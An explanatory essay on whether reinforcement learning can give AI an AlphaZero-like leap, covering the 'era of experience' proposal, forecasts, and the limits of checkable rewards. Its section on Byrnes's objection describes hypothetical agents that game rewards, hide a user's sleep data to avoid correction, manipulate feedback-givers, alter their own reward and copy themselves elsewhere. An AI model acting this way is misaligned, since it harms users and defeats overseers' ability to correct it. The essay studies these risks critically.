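| Late-evening runs | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Morning walks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

With the first weights, the agent recommends evening runs because steps count for so much. After two weeks, the user reports being exhausted. The upper level then moves weight from steps to sleep, making the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so morning walks now earn a higher reward than evening runs. The user gave one piece of feedback, while the tracker supplied thousands of measurements. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning in this way.

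### Three eras

Silver and Sutton place their proposal in a history of three eras. In the era of simulation, RL systems mastered tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward. Besides Go and chess, these included poker, the video game StarCraft II and solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The methods did not carry over to open-ended problems, which have many goals, none of them exactly defined.

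The era of human data came next. Language models could attempt almost any task because people had written about almost everything, and most of the field moved away from agents that learn by trial and error. Silver and Sutton think the field thereby lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They point to AlphaZero, which they say found fundamentally new strategies and changed how people play. The effect on human play is less clear, at least in Beheim's data on openings.

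The field also neglected several RL techniques. RLHF let developers rely on human raters instead of a value network like AlphaGo's, and exploration was less necessary for models already trained on human behavior. Silver and Sutton expect researchers to revive these techniques in the era of experience and to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth of language models.

Silver and Sutton thought existing technology was a strong enough foundation for this because companies had released prototype agents that could operate computers, and RL had begun to solve what they call open-ended problems in "rich reasoning spaces". They cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 for the second claim.

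Those examples don't quite support the conclusion. A proof checker marked AlphaProof's attempts, and simple rules checked R1-Zero's answers, so both systems learned from exact rewards. By the paper's own account, RL had always done well with exact rewards and failed without them. The computer-using agents worked in messier settings, but their existence doesn't show that RL can learn from vague or conflicting signals. Silver and Sutton also list much research still to do, including better exploration in the real world and ways to estimate value when the outcome is years away. So they are best understood as claiming that a foundation exists, though much of the method is still missing.

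Silver and Sutton predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement and eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They also predicted that agents would gain abilities in many domains that no human has. They wrote that the transition was "imminent" and might already have begun. But a decade of slow progress would not refute their predictions, because they named no benchmark and gave no date by which experience would overtake human data or agents would surpass people.

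Silver and Sutton do give one reason to expect fields to progress at different speeds, which is that physical experience takes time. Even an AI-designed drug still needs lengthy trials. AlphaZero could play millions of chess games in a few hours, but a fitness agent has to wait weeks to see whether a user's resting heart rate has fallen.

### Whether measured signals capture what people want

Winning was all that anyone wanted AlphaGo to do, so its reward matched its goal exactly, whereas a step count is only a proxy for fitness. This gap between reward and goal is the weakest point of Silver and Sutton's argument. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on making RL agents pursue the goals people intend, attacked it within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

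Byrnes agrees with much of the paper, including its forecast that such agents will become extremely capable, but disagrees about what they will do with their abilities. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can get more reward by taking the tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. If the reward measures sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result five years away might bribe the examiner.

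In the fitness example above, suppose the paint shaker produces a step score of 3 and leaves the other two signals unchanged. The shaker earns a reward of 1.8 with the first weights and 0.9 with the new ones, both far higher than any real exercise would earn. If the user complains again, the system can cut the weight on steps almost to zero, but most of the weight then falls on sleep, and drugging the user becomes the best plan. Byrnes imagines a system with 100 such signals and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of signals leads to dangerous behavior, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

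Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of this objection, and they answer that people can correct a bad reward over time. If an agent that maximizes paperclip production begins to cause concern, the system can change the reward long before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. People do the same with each other when they notice someone gaming a target. Silver and Sutton say only that such corrections will "often" work, and they do not guarantee perfect alignment. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

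Byrnes accepts this answer for present systems. When an RL agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points while its boat was on fire, its developers could switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this cycle to keep working for some time and to produce increasingly impressive demonstrations. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle.

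The exercise plans show why an agent might do so. Under the first weights, it gets a reward of 0.46 from evening runs. If the user complains, it will have to switch to morning walks, which score 0.34 under the old weights and 0.31 under the new ones. Both rewards are lower, so an agent that can predict the complaint has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by hiding the user's sleep data. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan over months or years, and that ability would also let an agent foresee and avoid correction. Byrnes considers limiting the reward to the next hour, which might reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive.

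Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can view human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measured signals as a means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then raise its reward by pressuring or manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

Even if the reward is right, an agent of this type may misjudge plans in situations unlike those in training, because it relies on a learned estimate of each plan's value. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding if they took it, but their learned values lead them to refuse it, and some even take medicine that blocks its effect. An agent could similarly act to change its own reward. The reward corrects the agent's estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer.

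Byrnes argues from examples that every combination of signals is dangerous, and most of the examples require an agent powerful enough to coerce people or deceive them for long periods. His case is much less convincing for a fitness app than for the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton predict. But their paper doesn't explain why those agents would allow people to correct them, and Byrnes has the stronger argument on that point.

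One possible fix is to have a language model judge the results. It could read the request "improve my fitness" and recognize that a paint shaker doesn't count. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that failures of this kind will return in future RL agents because their reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". Silver and Sutton's neural-network reward seems to allow a language model, though. A strong agent can still learn to fool such a judge, as happens in RLHF. The reward would also depend on human text, which the proposal was supposed to leave behind.

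None of this rules out an AlphaZero-style leap. But while a superhuman score in Go means playing better than any human, an agent could become superhuman at raising step counts without making anyone fitter. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before RL can produce extreme capabilities. If so, reward hacking would slow the forecast leap as well as make it more dangerous.

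### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). On April 27, 2026, his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement by Cooley, the company's legal adviser. It was Europe's largest seed round, or first major investment in a startup, at the time. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google and the chipmaker Nvidia joined. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million. Silver has promised to give away everything he personally earns from the company, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round*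 (2026).

The company says its mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence" by building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Silver told WIRED that such a system should discover "new forms of science or technology or government or economics" (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, 2026). Sequoia's Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without pretraining (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*).

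This is a stricter program than the one in the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton praised AlphaProof, which had started from human proofs, and said that the transition might already have begun with language models. Ineffable plans to start without human data, as AlphaZero did. Its success would support the claim that experience can replace human knowledge, but would be little evidence that RL can take a language model equally far. Nor would language models be discredited if Ineffable failed, because they start with the human knowledge that it plans to do without.

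According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, cofounded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sutton rejects language models as a base for such agents. He also thinks the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so an agent must keep correcting its understanding.

In June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud for its computing infrastructure, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). One of the four, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program,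 and will do the same job at Ineffable.

The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Ineffable's first public result, paper or demonstration around November 2027, with an 80% range from April 2027 to September 2029. It gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will be in games or simulated environments. Such a result could show that the new system learns faster or more broadly than AlphaZero, but not that an agent can learn from the step counts, exam results and other imperfect signals that Silver and Sutton's argument depends on.

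## The forecast that reinforcement learning on language models is enough

Ineffable Intelligence wants to do without human data. Most of the leading laboratories are instead betting on keeping the pretrained language model and adding far more RL. On this view, an AlphaZero-style leap requires only more computing power and a much wider range of tasks with reliable rewards.

### How pretraining makes the reward reachable

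A system learns very little from trial and error until one of its attempts succeeds. AlphaZero did not have this problem in Go, because one side won every game it played against itself. A language model working on a given problem has no opponent and can fail on every attempt.

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, explained how pretraining helps language models avoid the slow start of RL in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025). In RL papers from around 2017, the learning curve stays flat for a long time while the agent works out the basics of its world, then rises sharply once it finds some easy rewards. Language models mostly skip the flat part because pretraining has already taught them to do some of the tasks.

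A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, as in the earlier GRPO example, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of getting the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs is

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

A base model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts learns something from 34% of its groups of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 is useful. A network with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens, would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, so RL would never get started.

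The model also has to surpass the people it learned from. Douglas points to Go and chess, where RL taught DeepMind's programs things no human knew, using only a clean reward. He sees nothing in the algorithm that would prevent the same result in a language model, given enough computation. As the model improves, it starts to solve problems that were previously out of reach, and these give it new rewards to learn from. But progress stops if practice at one level of difficulty doesn't help with the next, or if nobody can supply problems at the right level, as self-play did automatically in Go.

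In early 2025, laboratories had plenty of room to scale RL. A newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL stage of R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions pretraining a model. Douglas said that laboratories wanted to get the algorithm right before spending more, and compared this to delaying a space mission because a ship that leaves later will fly faster.

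### Three separate predictions

People who say that RL on language models is "enough" may be predicting that models will beat the best humans wherever a program can check the answer, that they will have new ideas comparable to Move 37, or that they will surpass humans at nearly everything. Evidence for one of these can be weak evidence for another. A model could prove more theorems than any mathematician by persistently combining known techniques, without having any such new ideas, and a model with brilliant mathematical ideas could still be a poor manager.

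Epoch AI distinguished clearly between fields where answers can be checked and general ability. It gave a 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be better than the top human mathematicians at proving theorems. To count, the AI would have to find a correct proof or disproof of an arbitrary mathematical statement within 30 days, and succeed more often than any individual mathematician could. Its essay compares the situation to the years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when DeepMind surprised most forecasters by rapidly scaling up computing power.

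Epoch AI did not expect the same success in ordinary jobs. It gave the example of video editing, where the knowledge of what makes an edit good mostly isn't written down and judging each decision takes slow, expensive feedback. Douglas similarly told Patel that AI would probably do Nobel Prize-winning work, or at least help with it, before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the scientific work can be checked along the way.

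### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison with AlphaGo in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he divided AlphaGo's training into imitation and the self-play that then made it superhuman. Language models had been through only the imitation step, and useful text was running out. Aschenbrenner wrote that an equivalent of the self-play step for language models would help overcome the shortage and "ultimately be the key to surpassing human-level intelligence".

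Aschenbrenner also predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, meaning a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based that date less on AlphaGo than on other trends, mainly extending the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and then adding gains from giving models tools, memory and time to think. He guessed that a small amount of RL might teach a model to plan and correct its own errors, so that it could use millions of tokens on a problem instead of hundreds. He warned that progress might stall if nobody found a way past the data shortage.

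On December 13, 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power was growing but there is only one internet to train on. He expected future systems to reason and said that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reports that he compared this to the best chess programs, which even the best human players can't predict. Sutskever gave no deadline and didn't say that RL on language models would be enough. Unpredictability alone is a poor sign of strength, because a beginner's moves can also surprise a grandmaster.

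Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defined Move 37 in a widely quoted post on X in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. He used the term for when an AI trained by trial and error discovers actions that are "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". He called this an emergent phenomenon that only large-scale RL can achieve, and said that imitating experts will not produce it. If he is right, such moves require RL, but adding RL to a language model may not be enough.

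Karpathy's later statements don't settle whether reinforcement learning (RL) on language models is enough. In October 2025 he argued in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* that RL is terrible but everything else is much worse, and that AGI was a decade away. Two months later, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that training on verifiable rewards had led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

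Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of the startup Mechanize, predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that scaling up RL would "soon" bring the same jump that GPT-3 did. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could handle many tasks after seeing a few examples, whereas earlier models had needed separate training for each. The three expected that developers would train models in thousands of different environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and that the models would then adapt quickly to tasks they had never seen.

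Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the work involved on DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly six years of nonstop work to do them all. The RL stage used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Matching the compute that leading laboratories use for pretraining would take about $6 \times 10^{26}$, a thousand times as many, so the model would need around 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They think 10,000 years is the right order of magnitude, about as much labor as went into the video game GTA V.

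They proposed to get these tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The original program serves as the verifier, because a correct copy must behave identically to it. Mechanize builds RL environments, so it profits if laboratories believe this forecast. But its founders doubted that the method would automate all work. They thought a model might rebuild very complex software and still be bad at management and at planning outside software.

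Julian Schrittwieser, a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers who now works at Anthropic, projected in autumn 2025 that models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 and that at least one could match human experts across multiple industries before the end of 2026, according to PPC Land. He based these forecasts on recent trends in measured performance, not on an analogy with board games.

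### Amodei's argument from breadth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the current method can lead to general ability. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he said that RL follows the same pattern as pretraining, in which performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees this on math contests and a wide variety of other tasks.

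Amodei expects reinforcement learning (RL) to generalize beyond checkable tasks if models train on a broad enough range of tasks. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and its abilities didn't carry over well to other kinds of text. Abilities began to generalize with its successor, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact task before. RL started with math contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalize too. The aim is to cover enough skills that the model can handle new ones without being taught each one.

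This is a reasonable guess, but the text for GPT-2 was already on the internet, while somebody has to build most RL tasks and make sure their rewards are hard to cheat. The estimate of 10,000 years of tasks gives some idea of how much work that could be.

Amodei's doubts concern tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He is "almost certain" there is a reliable path to these too, because Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to others. If there is no such path, he expects models to master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

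Amodei's dates have moved a little. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which requires intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). A few weeks later he told Patel that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years and had a "hunch", more like 50/50, that it would take one to three. He expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years.

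Within a year, the company's forecast changed from a window of a few months to a 50% chance within a window of about two years. Amodei had always described his own date as a hunch that might be off by a year or two, but the company's statement to the government didn't convey that uncertainty.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel has interviewed many of these people, and for a long time he doubted their conclusion. In a December 2025 essay, he noted that laboratories were paying an industry to build RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel (Patel, 2025). He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

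On November 13, 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

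Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. By his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving open problems, starting with ones that perhaps nobody had tried hard to solve, and then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never made discoveries by connecting ideas from them. By late 2026 they were doing that in mathematics, with hundreds of important results.

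The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but argues that a great deal must be possible without those abilities, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

He then argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and they care about many obscure conjectures mainly because a proof might lead to a new theory. AI laboratories want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can use it without knowing why it works. Working through a long list of well-defined candidates is therefore much more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

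Patel's main example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models. Douglas has argued to him that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognized that attention, its central mechanism, could help a network pass information across long sequences and make training easier to parallelize. If Douglas is right, a very persistent system that knew all the related work might have invented the transformer sooner.

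This gives Patel a way out of his old dilemma. His forecast requires RL to produce only one narrow specialist, an excellent AI researcher, whereas Amodei's requires RL to generalize from checkable tasks to all the others. The AI researcher can then invent whatever is still missing, including a way to learn on the job. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

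AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. The evaluation organization METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, although spending doesn't measure how much the agents helped them.

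One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is choosing what to measure, and that most of the work is done once researchers have turned a vague goal into a number that a model can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures. These include how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open math problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to be general, so an improvement shows up on many measures at once. For example, researchers first tested the transformer on translation, and it also worked for images.

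Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. A study that Patel paid for compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so Patel sees no reason why an AI system couldn't do it too.

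The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computation checking takes. A computer can check a proof with little computation and with certainty, but testing a training recipe means training a model, and a recipe that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. For this reason, Epoch AI doubted in 2025 that reasoning models would automate all AI research within a few years. Patel's argument works best where small experiments predict the results of large ones. This was true of some important discoveries, including the transformer, but success in mathematics can't show how many of the remaining discoveries it is true of.

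### Ege Erdil's lower estimate

Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's three authors, now works at Google DeepMind and is much less confident than Patel. In a discussion published on November 27, 2026, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considered whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as over 50%, though Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years.

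They differ over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers takes a year to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. If each improvement also takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second generation needs 0.75 years, the third 0.56, and so on. All the later generations would arrive within four years, unless some other limit stopped them. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work, the steps last 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows.

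A fixed supply of chips makes the slower case more likely, because researchers who think faster still have to wait for their experiments. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to a loop that continues for many orders of magnitude and produces, say, ten years of progress in six months.

His median date for full automation is 2040. This is compatible with the 20% estimate because he expects progress to continue more gradually if there is no explosion. He still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

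### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months from March 2025 | True at Anthropic and some of its customers, by Amodei's account |
| Douglas: coding agents do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work | Between the end of 2025 and May 2026 | Broadly true during 2026 |
| Schrittwieser: models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Broadly true for software |
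| Schrittwieser: a model matches experts across multiple industries | End of 2026 | Few weeks left, and unlikely |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Window open, not yet met |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Epoch AI: better than top mathematicians at proofs, 3 in 5 chance | End of 2027 | Not yet due, with rapid progress |
| Barnett and colleagues: a GPT-3 moment for RL | "Soon" | Too vague to score |

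Aschenbrenner's prediction about longer thinking has also done well. He had imagined a model spending millions of tokens on one problem. In *Noam Brown* (September 2026), Patel interviewed Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, about the system that had just solved the Millennium Prize problem. Its 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. Brown explained that reasoning models do better the longer they think, and that running many agents at once allows more thinking without a wait of years. He was describing a trend and gave no date for an AlphaZero-style leap. Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026) and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

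The evidence on day-long work comes from software engineering, where models now complete tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Such tasks are easier than a normal day's work, though, because someone has already decided what needs doing and what counts as finished.

Amodei's forecast about code shows how much the wording of a prediction matters. He calls the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion" because engineers do much besides typing code. In February 2026, after the share at Anthropic had passed 90%, he estimated the total speedup from coding models at only 15–20%.

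The forecasts of general ability have done worse. In November 2026, eleven days after predicting superintelligence by 2030, Patel said that current models are still worse than humans at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Early in 2025, Epoch AI had predicted that AI would surpass mathematicians before it surpassed people in jobs such as video editing.

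## The objection that most tasks lack a simulator and a checkable reward

Skeptics argue that AlphaZero owed its rise to features of Go that most valuable work lacks. A Go program can return to any position and play it out a million times, the rules never change, and the winner is always clear. The owner of a company can't go back to January and try another plan, and a scientist with a new theory may have no score to check it against. This difference would also explain why models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in video editing.

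### AlphaGo trained on people's opinions

Karpathy illustrated the objection in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1. In his post *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would choose which position they preferred in each of perhaps 100,000 pairs of Go positions, and a reward model trained on their choices would replace winning as the source of reward.

Karpathy expected little from such a program. Its reward would measure how a position looks to people, not whether it leads to a win. Worse, the program would soon hack this reward by reaching odd positions that the reward model overrated. A language model under RLHF may likewise start answering many prompts with "The the the the the". Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but further training produces new ones, so they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand updates.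 AlphaGo could train for much longer because its reward came from the rule that decides who won, which no sequence of moves can exploit.

Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, since picking the best of several poems about paperclips is easier than writing one. But he wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He thought the problem was hard but solvable, and that solving it would give language models a real chance of beating humans at open-ended problems.

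Within months, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed that RL works for language models when a program can check the answers. In June 2025, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, warned against drawing broad conclusions from this. His Interconnects newsletter essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes adding more data and subjects to the existing method from using RL where rewards are much sparser. Lambert thought more RL was very likely the next source of progress, but found it very unclear whether the new problems would teach models anything different in kind.

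The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with the speed of progress. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative and still "normal". In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing. That requires people to use the technology, so slow adoption also slows innovation. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. A company learns about rare accidents mainly by putting cars on the road, but it can't responsibly deploy many cars until they handle rare accidents well.

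### A restaurant as a training task

In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that to practice a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. A task can fall short because it has no efficient simulator, its results come slowly, or people don't agree on what counts as success. Planning a new restaurant has all three problems.

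Suppose a developer uses GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and the model writes eight plans for one restaurant. To compare them fairly, the developer would have to test every plan with the same street, cook, competitors and opening month. Programmers can create identical conditions for code by copying a project into hundreds of containers. Patel told Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, that if everything else is identical, whatever the successful attempt did differently must be what worked (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*, June 2026).

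The developer cannot test restaurant plans in identical copies of one town. If the developer opens restaurants in eight different towns, a good plan may fail because a local factory closed. Suppose a better plan raises a restaurant's chance of surviving three years from 50% to 60%. To show this by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the developer would need about 390 restaurants for each plan.

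Even if the developer could pay for the restaurants, each update would have to wait three years for results, so a training run of 100 updates would take 300 years. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours. The developer could reward first-month sales instead, but a plan can raise those by selling meals below cost.

Even if a perfect simulator returned the three-year outcome in a second, the developer would still have to choose a rule for ranking outcomes, and more computing power doesn't help with that choice. Suppose one plan earns $200,000 a year, but the owner works 80 hours a week and the cooks keep quitting. Another earns $120,000 with a 45-hour week and a stable staff. Investors may prefer the higher profit, while the owner may prefer the shorter week.

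Other tasks have only some of these problems. Patel's example is computer use, where he thought progress had been surprisingly slow. It is easy to check whether a package is on its way, but an online shop will block anyone who tries a thousand checkouts at once, and building a copy of every website takes a lot of labor. Patel calls the missing property "grindability". Writing jokes has the opposite problem, because a model can write a thousand versions in a minute but people disagree about which are funny.

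| Task | Cheap replays | Time until the result | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Yes | Minutes or less | Yes |
| Rewriting a program in another language | Yes | Seconds | Yes, identical behavior |
| Ordering from an online shop | Only on a copy of the site | Minutes | Yes |
| Telling a joke | Yes | Seconds, with a listener | No |
| Recommending a new diet | No | Years | Largely |
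| Opening a restaurant | No | Years | In part |
| Founding a new field of mathematics | Yes | Decades | No |

Being able to replay a task many times matters because current RL methods learn little from each attempt. People open successful restaurants without a simulator, after seeing at most a few dozen from the inside. The objection therefore applies to current RL methods, and a method that learned from as few attempts as a person does would avoid much of the problem.

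### A theory whose value took a century to show

Patel and Sanderson also discussed an extreme case, the origin of group theory, which is the mathematics of symmetry. By the 16th century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to degree four. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied how rearranging the variables in an expression changes it. Rearranging the letters in $ab + cd$ gives only three different expressions, which makes it possible to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Lagrange had found the right question but didn't solve the problem for degree five, where the same approach would need an expression in five letters that takes only three or four forms. No such expression exists.

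In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula in radicals for solving polynomial equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then began to study the symmetries of the roots of polynomial equations. Reviewers rejected his papers, and he died in 1832 at the age of 20. Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846, and Camille Jordan gave group theory something like its modern form in 1870. In the 20th century, Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks.

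It is hard to think of a reward that would have encouraged Galois at the time. A reward for solving famous problems would have gone to Abel, who had already settled the question. Expert judges read Galois's work and rejected it.

Sanderson suggests rewarding ideas for how much they explain with small concepts, though he doesn't think this would be easy. For example, if a new definition takes 200 lines to state and shortens each of ten known proofs by 100 lines, it saves a net 800 lines, which a computer could calculate immediately. But in 1830 there were few proofs for group theory to shorten, so this reward would have come late too. Sanderson points out, however, that people recognized general relativity as a good theory right away.

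### Wei's argument from verification

One reply to the objection is to forecast AI progress by how easily tasks can be checked. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, notes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. He proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

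Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions come in degrees of quality, so that it is easy to rank them.

The restaurant has only the last of these, because profit is a number. Wei's own example of a hard case is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test.

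People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, a computer can check millions of attempts. Developers can even reward translations from Java to Python, one of Karpathy's 2024 examples of a task without a checkable reward, by running both programs on thousands of inputs and comparing the outputs.

Wei's main example of the consequences is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. It worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A system like this doesn't have to generalize, because the solution to a single open problem can be valuable in itself. Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties, and mathematics in 2026 has gone much as he expected.

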